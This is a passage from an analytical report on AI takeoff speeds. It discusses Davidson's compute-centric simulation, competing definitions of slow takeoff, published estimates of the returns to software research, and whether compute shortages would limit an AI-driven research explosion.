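To get from the gap to a number of years, Davidson simulated how AI changes the speed of its own development. The model repeats these steps:

1. **Spending.** Once AI can readily do about 6% of tasks, investors "wake up" to its value. Developers then use about three times as large a share of the world's AI chips in their biggest training run each year, until they reach a cap. Total spending on chips doubles roughly every three years.
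2. **Chips.** Each doubling of cumulative hardware research doubles the computing power that a dollar buys about five times.
3. **Software.** Each doubling of cumulative software research doubles efficiency about 1.25 times, so *r* is 1.25.
4. **Share of tasks.** Multiplying spending, computing power per dollar and software efficiency gives the effective compute of the largest training run, which determines how many tasks AI can do. In the best-guess scenario, AI can do 20% at 10^32 operations and 100% at 10^36.
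5. **Faster research.** AI takes over the research tasks it can do, and people concentrate on the others. If it does half of them, research speeds up by between two and eight times, depending on how much the remaining human tasks hold it back.
6. **Back to software.** Faster research improves software and chips more quickly, and a larger economy has more money for training. The next training run is therefore bigger, and AI can do more tasks.

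In a simple version of the model without automation, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year and crosses the gap in eight years. A more careful version with additional bottlenecks takes twelve years. When AI also helps with the research, takeoff lasts about five years.

Rough arithmetic gives a similar reduction. Suppose that AI does a share *f* of research and that this makes research 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. If *f* rises evenly from 20% to 100% while effective compute crosses the gap, each part of the crossing takes (1 − *f*) times as long as it otherwise would. The average of (1 − *f*) is 0.4, so a twelve-year crossing takes 4.8 years. The close match is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of research and the extra work that very large numbers of AI researchers could do.

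Davidson then ran the simulation 10,000 times with different parameter values. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, shorter than in the best-guess scenario, partly because the median gap was 3.3 orders of magnitude instead of four. AI research could also be easier to automate than other work, so AI might already be doing much of it when takeoff began.

The table gives the results in years and includes only runs that reached full automation by 2100. For the third column, Davidson assumed a lower median requirement for full automation, about 10^31 operations. The last column is his personal forecast.

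| Percentile | Main simulation | Lower compute requirement | Davidson's own forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 6.1 | 20 |

His own forecast has a wider spread than the model's because the model assumes that AI improves smoothly and that companies use it without delay. He gave about a 6% chance of a substantial jump around human level, meaning more than ten years of progress at once. Delays in using AI and collecting training data would make takeoff longer.

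The length of takeoff also depends on where you start measuring. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* also measures it from when AI can do 20% of AI research to when it can do all of it. By that measure, the paper gives about a 30% chance that takeoff lasts less than three years and a 70% chance that it lasts less than ten.

The most influential parameter is the compute needed for full automation, followed by the size of the gap. If full automation needs little compute, the gap can't be very large. In that case, developers will also still be using a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, so they can cross much of the gap just by using more chips. The next most influential parameters are how well research runs in parallel (λ) and the returns to software research.

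Davidson kept the slow rate of software progress from Cotra's report and called it conservative. A faster rate would shorten takeoff but also make it start sooner, so a forecaster can't just subtract the difference from Davidson's three years.

### Why "slow takeoff" is misleading

People used to call this kind of forecast a "slow takeoff", meaning that AI would improve smoothly instead of jumping. Davidson's model assumes smooth improvement, but in it AI still goes from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in only about three years. He thought Christiano was right to expect continuous progress, but that such progress could be very fast.

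A wider gap can make takeoff longer and still bring full automation sooner. Suppose full automation takes 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms, whatever the size of the gap. AI can then do 20% of tasks at 10^30 operations if the gap is six orders of magnitude, but not until 10^34 if it is two. With the wider gap, AI starts helping with research much earlier, which speeds up progress toward full automation.

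Christiano's 2018 definition is based on economic growth instead. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, he calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. The definition measures how abruptly growth speeds up and does not require deciding what share of tasks counts as the start.

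Even this "slow" takeoff would be faster than any growth in economic history. World output took about 19 years to double up to 2019. If the next four doublings took eight years, four, two and one, all four would take fifteen years.

Davidson compared successive doubling times, calling a takeoff slow if each doubling was at most twice as fast as the last and fast if one was at least four times as fast. His best guess was that a couple of doublings would be three or four times as fast as the one before, and that the ratio would then settle slightly below two. This forecast falls between the two categories. The ratio was between two and three for most doublings from 1500 to 1913 and has stayed below two since.

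The two definitions can also give different answers for the same future. If the share of tasks that AI can readily do rose from 20% to 100% in one year, but regulators kept AI out of most industries for decades, takeoff would be fast by Davidson's measure and could be slow by Christiano's. The reverse could happen if companies were slow to adopt early systems but adopted more capable ones at once. Davidson trusted his forecasts of capability more, since forecasting economic effects requires all the same assumptions plus predictions about regulation and adoption. But economists already measure output, whereas nobody has a good way to measure the share of tasks that AI can readily do.

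### Kannegieter's case for longer estimates

Trent Kannegieter's *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* accepts the feedback loop but gives five reasons to expect full automation later than the model predicts:

- The quality of training data may fall as AI-generated text fills the internet and copyright lawsuits restrict what developers can use.
- Language models may lack the abstract reasoning and common sense needed for safety-critical jobs, and more compute may not fix this.
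- AI may add less to economic output than the model assumes, which would leave less money for research.
- Research may run in parallel less well than the model assumes.
- A Chinese invasion of Taiwan could set chip production back by about 20 months.

These arguments are mostly about when takeoff would happen. If an invasion of Taiwan delayed both the start and end of takeoff by 20 months, takeoff would last just as long. It would last longer only if the disruption came after AI had reached 20% of tasks. Poor data could either delay takeoff or lengthen it, but the model doesn't include data. Davidson suggested that a fuller model might measure a combined gap in compute and data.

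The argument about parallel research affects the length of takeoff more directly. Kannegieter lowered λ from 0.7 to 0.1, which moved full automation from 2040 to 2045. Doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 62% when λ is 0.7, but by only 7% at the extreme value of 0.1. He defended a large penalty by arguing that secretive companies duplicate each other's work and inexperienced investors fund bad projects.

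The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that much the same is true of other industries. He found that the change added only two or three years under different settings. He also argued that if AI took over the coding and let the same researchers work twice as fast, no extra people would be there to duplicate work. Yudkowsky had drawn a similar distinction between speed and numbers in 2008. Another commenter thought that AI researchers would waste less effort than people because they could almost instantly share what they learned.

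Kannegieter agreed that "five years" applied only to the best-guess settings. His argument still matters because λ is one of the model's most influential parameters and nobody has measured it for AI researchers. But the right value depends on whether AI acts more like a larger workforce or a faster one.

### Shares of tasks and levels of intelligence

The effective-compute gap leaves out part of what Yudkowsky's scale was meant to describe. The share of tasks an AI system can do is weighted by 2020 wages, so two systems could both do 20% of tasks and have no abilities in common, if one handled routine correspondence and the other wrote software. If wages changed, the percentages would change without either system becoming more intelligent.

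A single scale of intelligence also describes such systems poorly. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* explains that narrow AI appears below humans on the usual linear scale because it can do so few tasks, even when it outperforms humans at some of them. Davidson's measure handles this better because it counts every task AI can do.

Davidson's measure also allows many specialized systems to reach 100% automation together. He thought this was the most natural reading of his model, though he expected a single system with all these abilities to follow soon after. Yudkowsky had ruled out such a combination in 2008, but the model assumes it is possible, so it can't be used to test whether he was right.

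The endpoint is also sensitive to a few difficult tasks. Suppose AI can do 20% of tasks at 10^32 operations and 99% at 10^34, but needs 10^37 for the last 1%. The gap from 20% to 100% is then five orders of magnitude, even though AI can do nearly all paid work after the first two. A forecaster might stop at 99% when predicting unemployment but need the last 1% when predicting research without any humans.

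Recent results in mathematics show how quickly AI can cross part of the range in one field. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% fourteen months later, according to QbitAI's "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (September 2026). The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the problems in the meantime and reduced their number from 50 to 43. Still, if effective compute was growing tenfold a year, it would have grown only about fifteenfold over that period.

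The result also weakens Kannegieter's claim, based on studies from 2022 and 2023, that there was no evidence of abstract reasoning in language models. It is less relevant to his concern about safety-critical work, where a system has to succeed nearly every time.

METR, which tests AI systems, measures the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, where length is the time a skilled human would need. "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) put this at 214 minutes for GPT-5. For recent models, the length at an 80% success rate has remained far shorter, so a model that often completes tasks of several hours may be reliable only on much shorter ones.

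This makes it difficult to say when AI reaches 20%. A company can profitably use a system that fails half the time if its work is easy to check, as a computer program with good tests often is. Where mistakes are expensive or hard to notice, the company may need 99% reliability. The width of the gap therefore depends partly on whether AI becomes reliable at most kinds of work at about the same time, which can't be inferred from a score on mathematics problems.

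## Estimating the returns to software research

How quickly a developer crosses the effective-compute gap depends partly on *r*, the returns to software research. Davidson's best guess of 1.25 is close enough to the threshold of 1 that a modest error in the data could change the prediction from accelerating software progress to slowing progress.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

To estimate *r*, a researcher needs data on how software improved over time and how much research went into it. The simplest method divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this the naive method. In computer vision, for example, training efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, or 1.33 times a year. Their figures imply that the number of people publishing on the subject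 doubled about every thirteen months, or 0.92 times a year. Dividing 1.33 by 0.92 gives an *r* of 1.45.

This works if both series have grown at steady rates for a long time, but it can fail badly when effort grows slowly. Suppose a team of fixed size improves a program for ten years. Its yearly effort has not grown, so the method divides by zero and *r* comes out infinite. But the team's cumulative effort has grown every year, and a calculation that accounts for this gives a finite value.

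A more careful method is to fit Jones's equation to the whole history, finding the values of λ and β that make the observed improvements most likely given the effort in each period. This requires at least four observations of software quality, and in practice many more, because progress is uneven. Where Erdil and colleagues had only an average growth rate, they started with a very wide range of possible values for each parameter and used that rate to narrow the ranges.

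Even a long history may not be enough to estimate λ and β separately. If effort and software both grow exponentially, λ = 1 with β = 0.5 fits exactly as well as λ = 0.5 with β = 0.25, so the data establish only that *r* is 2.

### Papers, authors and saved compute

Neither series measures exactly what the theory requires. Most studies of AI measure software quality by the training compute that better software saves. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a November 2025 post for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill admit that this approach assumes all software from a given year is equally good, which is doubtful.

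Estimates of the saving also vary widely, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) warns that they depend on limited data and dubious statistical assumptions. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) points out that companies' decisions about how much compute to use may depend on algorithms that outsiders can't see. Suppose a company discovers a better algorithm and therefore pays for a larger training run. A statistician who sees only the larger run may credit compute with a gain that came from the algorithm.

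The usual proxy for research effort is the number of authors or papers in a field, but it can be hard to decide which research to count. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues considered studying the falling price of light, but left it out because electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed and they could not work out which research to include.

Language models raise the same problem. Many of them use residual connections, which let information skip over layers of a network, and this idea owes a lot to work in computer vision. Counting only language papers leaves out that work, but counting all vision papers too adds many that have nothing to do with language models.

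Counting research effort narrowly or broadly can change *r* considerably. When a field is new, a narrow count starts near zero and can grow much faster than a broad one. Faster growth in measured effort means a lower *r* for the same improvement in software.

### The US economy and a chess program

The best-known estimate of the returns to research in general comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom and colleagues. They compared research effort in the United States with total factor productivity, or how much the economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. To estimate the number of researchers, they divided spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.27, while their own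 method gives about 0.32.

Bloom and colleagues also found that ideas were getting harder to find in computer hardware, farming and drug development. This implies that β is above 0, but *r* can still be above 1. Davidson's model, for example, uses an *r* of about 5 for computer hardware, because chips improved much faster than the effort to improve them grew.

Erdil and colleagues refitted the figures for the whole US economy and got an *r* of about 0.25. They could not rule out, from the same data, that research effort had no effect on productivity. Research effort and productivity rise together so closely that 67 years of figures contain about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent years would. Most economists believe that more researchers raised US productivity, but they need evidence other than these figures to support that.

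Erdil and colleagues had better data on Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers estimate how many rating points each new version gains and know how many points extra computing time is worth. They treated a gain of about 99 points as equivalent to doubling the computing time, so a version that gained 99 points counted as twice as efficient. They measured effort by the number of tests that the project ran each day on proposed changes. From 255 observations of the program's efficiency, they estimated *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is slightly below the threshold of 1, but the standard error is too large to exclude a value above it.

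Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, so the naive method would have given an estimate of 2.4. This is almost three times the better estimate, and it is above the threshold instead of below it.

### Estimates for AI

Erdil and colleagues also studied four kinds of software for which they had only an average rate of improvement and a count of authors. Two are branches of AI, computer vision and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards). The other two are older: SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming, which finds the best plan within given limits.

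| Field | Time for efficiency to double | *r* by the naive method | Central estimate of *r* | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The high figure for SAT solvers has a weak basis. The two-year doubling time comes from combining the usual rate of Moore's Law with another paper's statement that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

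For the two branches of AI, the central estimate is almost the same as the naive ratio, with a margin of error added. The naive method's error may be smaller here than in chess, because the number of AI researchers has grown much faster than chess testing did. But a single growth rate per field isn't enough to check this.

*Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Epoch AI's summary of these results, gives the most weight to chess because chess has the best data. It concludes that an *r* above 1 is very plausible for software, but that the evidence for an explosion through software alone is not strong.

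Eth and Davidson were more confident in March 2025. They compared how fast software had improved in several areas of machine learning and computer science with how fast the number of human researchers had grown. They judged that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown, which makes *r* greater than 1. Both analyses rely heavily on researcher counts and average rates of improvement, so their agreement that *r* could be above 1 is weaker support than two independent findings would be.

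*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, uses a single default value of 1.25 for the returns to software research, citing Erdil and colleagues. None of their five software estimates is 1.25, so the default is a rough summary of fields that differ widely, though *GATE* allows for uncertainty of about a factor of ten in β, the parameter it derives from this figure.

Ho and Whitfill extended the method to language models, using the number of published papers as the measure of effort. According to Chan and colleagues, their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Language models have the highest central estimate, and their 90% interval, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both include 1.

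Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring effort by staff and compute at OpenAI from late 2022. By their figures, staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute about 3.7-fold. They gave compute a weight of 0.67, its estimated share of research spending, and assumed that algorithms became about three times as efficient each year. Dividing the growth in efficiency by the weighted growth in inputs, all in natural logarithms, gives

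*r* = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The same field therefore has an *r* of about 1.9 when effort is measured in papers and just under 1 when it is measured by OpenAI's staff and compute. The lower figure leaves out academic research, which OpenAI also draws on. Academic research has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise *r*.

The choice of output series matters just as much. With the sixfold yearly gain from Ho's study of benchmark scores, the same formula gives an *r* of 1.56.

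### Tenfold speed in seventeen months

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate how quickly research would speed up after full automation. Averaging the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39. The calculation has three steps:

1. The growth rate of software is proportional to A^(λ−β), or A^0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, which is about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long.
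2. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, or about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine.
3. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

After that, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

A λ of 1.40 is hard to accept, however. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas theorists usually assume λ is at most 1. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic. They explain that the data are too thin to estimate λ and β separately, but they hope the ratio is still about right. Even if it is, the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, which can't be calculated from the ratio alone.

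Suppose λ is 1 and *r* is still 1.39. Then β is 1/1.39, or 0.72, and the difference falls from 0.39 to 0.28. Each doubling takes 2^(−0.28), or 82%, as long as the last. Software now has to double about twelve times before research is ten times as fast:

4.5 × (1 − 0.82^12)/(1 − 0.82) ≈ 23 months

With Davidson's λ of 0.7 and the same *r*, it takes about 32 months.

The length of the first doubling is also debatable. Chan and colleagues take their figure of 4.5 months from the study of benchmark scores. Estimates from text prediction suggest eight months, in which case research would reach tenfold speed after 31 months if λ is 1.40 and after 41 months if λ is 1.

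On the other hand, the calculation starts at today's pace, though full automation would add an enormous number of researchers at once. Models such as Davidson and Houlden's treat this initial speed-up separately, and it would shorten all of these times. None of the times applies if *r* is below 1, which two of the three intervals allow. Research would then slow down, whatever its initial pace.

### Which way the errors push

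Chan and colleagues list several reasons why the true *r* could differ from these estimates. It could be lower because AI researchers have had rapidly growing supplies of compute, so some software progress may be due to extra chips. Suppose the number of researchers doubles each year, compute quadruples, and software becomes three times as good. If we credit the researchers with all of the progress, *r* is log 3/log 2, or 1.58. If compute counts equally with researchers as an input, effort grows by a factor of √(2 × 4), or 2.83, and *r* is only 1.06.

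Extra compute may also have made some discoveries possible. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature survey and some small tests by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest algorithmic advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would presumably make fewer such discoveries. When Ho and Whitfill make a simple adjustment for the compute that experiments need, they divide all their estimates by three, which puts them all below 1.

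Another omission makes *r* look too low. Most estimates count only improvements in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. They leave out later training and the software that lets a model use tools, both of which have made AI much more useful. If the effort series already includes the people who made these improvements, counting their results would raise *r*. For example, if pre-training efficiency doubles twice a year and the other improvements add a third doubling, including them would raise *r* by half.

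The effect of the difference between training a model and running it is less clear. The threshold of 1 assumes that software twice as good supplies twice as many AI researchers. This is exactly right if "twice as good" means that each AI researcher needs half as much compute to run. But the estimates for AI measure savings in training or, for reinforcement learning, how much experience a system needs. Better training methods give a company a more capable model, but not necessarily more copies of it.

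The difference can change the threshold that *r* must exceed for progress to accelerate. The threshold would be 2 if doubling training efficiency increased useful research effort by only 41%, and 0.5 if it quadrupled that effort. Chan and colleagues assume that it doubles the effort, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

Capability could well count for more than that, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. The price of running a model at a given level of performance has also fallen very quickly. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that it fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, though some of that came from cheaper hardware. Older kinds of software, such as chess programs and SAT solvers, fit the theory better in this respect because their efficiency is measured by how fast they run, but they don't do AI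 research.

Jones's equation may also fail when research grows very quickly. Economists developed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but an intelligence explosion could multiply the research workforce by a hundred within months. Ho and Whitfill point out that with infinitely many excellent researchers, the equation gives infinite progress in five minutes. Real researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed an alternative equation that limits how much can be done at once, but its parameters are even harder to estimate.

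These corrections can't be added up, because the size of most of them is unknown. Several could change *r* by a factor of two or more, and the central estimates for AI are all less than a factor of two above the threshold. Even the language-model interval, the only one of Ho and Whitfill's that excludes values below 1, is therefore weak evidence that the true figure is above 1. A 90% interval covers the uncertainty within one model and one pair of proxies, but not the possibility that the model or proxies are wrong.

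### Ho and Whitfill's call for experiments

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have already got most of what they can from the historical record, and that experiments would now teach them more. They propose three kinds:

- **Data:** train models with different combinations of algorithms and data, to find out how much "software progress" really comes from better data. If most of it does, they would think a software intelligence explosion less likely.
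- **Compute budgets:** give researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and compare how many useful improvements they find.
- **Scale:** test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

The second experiment would give some researchers more compute at random, which would help separate the effect of compute from that of the number of researchers, since the two have grown together. It could still mislead if the researchers worked only on small models. Testing an algorithm at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model, so very few organizations could do it. Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle the question, and interpreting some of the results would still require a model.

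One reader of the post doubted this approach. The reader preferred to examine the tasks AI must take over before an explosion could start, and the obstacles to that, such as AI systems' difficulty learning from little data or while in use. This would help estimate when full automation might arrive, but not whether progress would speed up afterwards, which *r* is used to predict.

### The argument about compounding

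The positions Hanson and Yudkowsky took on compounding in 2008 now correspond to different values of one parameter, *r*. The steady growth Hanson expected requires *r* to be close to 1, and the explosion Yudkowsky expected requires it to be clearly above 1. Published estimates of *r* include about 0.25 for the US economy and about 5 for computer hardware. Estimates for AI software fall on both sides of 1.

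This has narrowed the disagreement about compounding but not settled it. A reliable estimate of 0.6 for language models would be strong evidence against an explosion through software alone, while a reliable estimate of 1.8 would be evidence against the view that diminishing returns will prevent one.

Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement over comparisons continues, though, as a choice between datasets. Hanson's preference for familiar cases with plenty of data favors the US economy and Stockfish, which both have central estimates below 1. Those who agree with Yudkowsky that self-improving AI is too different from earlier technologies will look to the fields most like self-improving AI. These have central estimates above 1 when effort is measured by authors or papers, but each of those estimates depends on a single average rate of progress.

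## Whether compute and unautomated tasks hold research back

An *r* above 1 makes progress accelerate only if automated researchers have everything else they need. They might run short of chips for experiments or have to wait while people do the tasks that AI can't. In Häggström's example, such waiting limits research to ten times its old speed because 10% of the work still goes at its old pace.

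How much a shortage matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between inputs, written σ.

### The substitution formula

Economists often combine two inputs with a constant-elasticity formula:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the compute available for experiments, L is human or AI research labour, and F is the research effort they produce together. The weight γ sets the importance of compute relative to labour. "Constant" means that σ does not depend on the amounts of K and L. At σ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so economists use its limit, F = K^γ L^(1−γ).

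Suppose that compute and labour have equal weights and both start at 1. Labour then rises to 1,000 while compute stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, the exponent inside the brackets is −1:

F = (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1000^(−1))^(−1) = 1/0.5005 ≈ 2

If σ is 2, the exponent is 0.5:

F = (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1000^0.5)^2 = 16.3^2 ≈ 266

The same thousandfold increase in researchers therefore doubles research effort in one case and multiplies it by 266 in the other. When σ is 0.5, even infinitely many researchers could at most double it, because the labour term shrinks to zero, leaving only the compute term. There is a similar ceiling for every σ below 1, though it rises steeply as σ approaches 1.

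| σ | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.714 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.909 | 18 | About 1,000 |
| 1 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 266 | No ceiling |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) put this formula into Jones's equation and worked out when software alone could produce an explosion. If σ is above 1, *r* has to exceed 1, the usual threshold. If σ is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's weight has to exceed 1. With a weight of two-thirds on compute and one-third on labour, *r* would have to exceed 3, which is why Ho and Whitfill divided their estimates by three to adjust for experiments.

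If σ is below 1, research effort eventually reaches its ceiling. Progress could then keep accelerating only if β were negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because it would let a fixed team of human researchers set off an explosion without help from AI.

These conditions describe the long run. If σ is 0.909, Whitfill and Wu's test rules out an endless explosion, but research effort could still grow about a thousandfold before compute stopped it. A forecaster who cares about the next few years needs to know how far σ is below 1.

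### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from what AI companies bought. A company that wants to do a given amount of research as cheaply as possible will use more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. The size of the change reveals σ:

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

Here w is the wage and p is the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute and the company responds by using four times as much compute per employee, σ is 2.

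The data start in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and run through 2024 for all four. Each observation covers one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu report 27 observations, but these dates allow only 25.

They took staff numbers from the business database PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other employees. They took wages from DeepMind's financial statements for 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI's for 2016 to 2018, and filled the gaps with job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They based the price of compute on the rental price of the chips each company was probably using, adjusted for how much computing a dollar bought.

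Research compute was the hardest input to measure. The technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for every company in every year.

Their baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, compute and labour replace each other easily, so a shortage of chips would not stop an intelligence explosion.

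They then changed one assumption to reflect that a company training larger models may need larger experiments, because an idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a big one. In this version, K is the number of experiments the company could run at close to the size of its largest training run, rather than its raw computing power. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory rules out a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

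The two versions differ because, relative to wages, computing became much cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. The companies came to spend a larger share of their research budgets on computing, and a buyer who spends a larger share on something that has become cheaper is using it to replace other things. But training runs grew so fast that the price of an experiment nearly as large as one rose relative to wages. If the companies were really buying experiments, they spent a larger share on something that was becoming more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

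There are reasons to doubt both figures. With a different way of pricing compute, the baseline estimate drops to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. Whitfill and Wu call this qualitatively similar, but it moves the estimate from above 1 to below it. The practical difference is smaller than that suggests, since with equal weights a σ of 0.89 would still let research effort grow about 300-fold. When they used only data from 2020 onwards, the baseline estimate was 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, which is too large to exclude values below 1.

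The estimate near 0 has a more basic problem. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes, which Whitfill and Wu warn could make the estimate badly wrong. The fixed ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which probably explains much of the very close fit.

On the other hand, if raw compute were the right input, as the baseline assumes, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not have changed the estimate of σ, but it changed it completely. A σ as low as 0.5 for raw compute is also hard to reconcile with developers' behavior. The formula treats its inputs alike, so at that σ a thousandfold increase in compute with the same staff would only double research effort. Yet developers have been adding compute much faster than staff and still want more. Their behavior is compatible with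 a low σ for frontier-sized experiments, because those have not become plentiful.

The same observations thus support opposite conclusions about an explosion, and collecting more of them would not help much until researchers agree on what K should measure. They now disagree about the form of the equation rather than the value of a parameter. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues still called the evidence on compute mixed. They consider it an open question whether useful experiments have to grow in proportion to training runs. Ho and Whitfill's proposed experiments or records from inside AI companies could help answer it.

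### Learning from small experiments

The most direct reply to the compute objection is that researchers may not need large experiments. If they can predict how an idea will perform at full scale from a run a thousandth of the size, they can test a thousand ideas with the compute that one full-scale run would use. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already extrapolate from very small runs, and that automated research could find better ways to do it.

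If σ is near 0, this reply works only if researchers keep getting better at extrapolating for as long as the explosion lasts. In Whitfill and Wu's equations, a fixed ability to extrapolate multiplies the number of useful experiments only once, and it changes neither the estimate of σ nor the conditions for an explosion.

To keep software growing at a steady rate, research effort has to grow 1/*r* times as fast as the software. On a rough calculation, if *r* is 1.39, the average that Chan and colleagues use, each doubling of software quality requires 2^(1/1.39), or about 1.65, times as many useful experiments. Ten doublings require almost 150 times as many. With a fixed stock of chips, each experiment would have to use about 1/150 as much computing as before and be just as informative.

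The transformer, whose advantage over older networks grew with scale, is evidence for both sides of this question. A single small test would have made it look much less important than it was. But Gundlach and colleagues measured its advantage by extending a trend from small models, the kind of extrapolation the reply depends on. This worked for an architecture already known to succeed, and it is harder to pick the next transformer from many unproven ideas.

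### Cheaper experiments

Better software can also reduce the computing that experiments and training runs need. Eth and Davidson observe that better algorithms have done this in the past, and they expect it to offset some of the shortage of chips. Suppose that software twice as good halves the computing needed for each experiment and each AI researcher. The same chips then support twice as many of both. Doubling both inputs in the substitution formula doubles research effort whatever σ is, so the threshold for acceleration returns to an *r* of 1.

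This works only if the same improvements reduce the compute needed for AI researchers and for experiments at about the same rate. They might not, since running an AI researcher mostly means using a trained model, whereas many experiments consist of training one. The experiments must also stay informative as they come to need less compute. Running twice as many at last year's level of capability eases the chip shortage if researchers can use the results to improve this year's systems, but not if they need to test ideas on something close to their best current system. Chan and colleagues note that better algorithms improve research runs and the largest training runs in the same proportion, so the number of frontier-sized experiments stays the same.

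Tom Davidson answers this point in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, where he works. He argues that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years. The world can therefore run fewer experiments near frontier size than it could a decade ago, yet algorithms have kept improving.

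If his history is right, a σ of almost 0 is hard to defend. With σ that low, progress should have slowed as these experiments became scarcer, unless researchers were getting better at learning from small ones, which would support the other reply. Whitfill and Wu's data can't be used to test the claim, because their fixed ratio of one-third rules out any such decline. The history also shows only that progress can continue with fewer large experiments while staff numbers grow quickly, not that it could become a hundred times faster.

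### Estimates from ordinary economies

Without good data on AI research, some people have used estimates of σ from other industries. Epoch AI cited a study by Oberfield and Raval that put the elasticity between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7, and concluded that an explosion through software alone would end before software became ten times as efficient. Davidson calculates that, with equal weights, this estimate implies AI software would improve only about six times as fast as it does today if companies added unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers tomorrow.

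He has several reasons for thinking that such figures do not carry over to AI research:

- Most studies measure what happens within a year or so of a change. Over longer periods σ comes out higher, perhaps because firms find new ways to use whatever they have in abundance. Davidson thinks that fast-thinking AI systems might reorganize research in days or weeks.
- The ratio of labour to capital in these studies often varies by only about a factor of two, but in an explosion research labour could grow by many factors of ten. Nobody has tested the formula over that range.
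- The studies measure the effect of having more workers, and say nothing about workers who think faster or better.
- A washing-machine factory can't do much of its work at a thousandth of the scale, whereas an AI laboratory often can. It can also stop a bad experiment early.
- AI can improve by several routes, such as better training data or better tools around a model, and progress could continue along whichever one needs the least compute.

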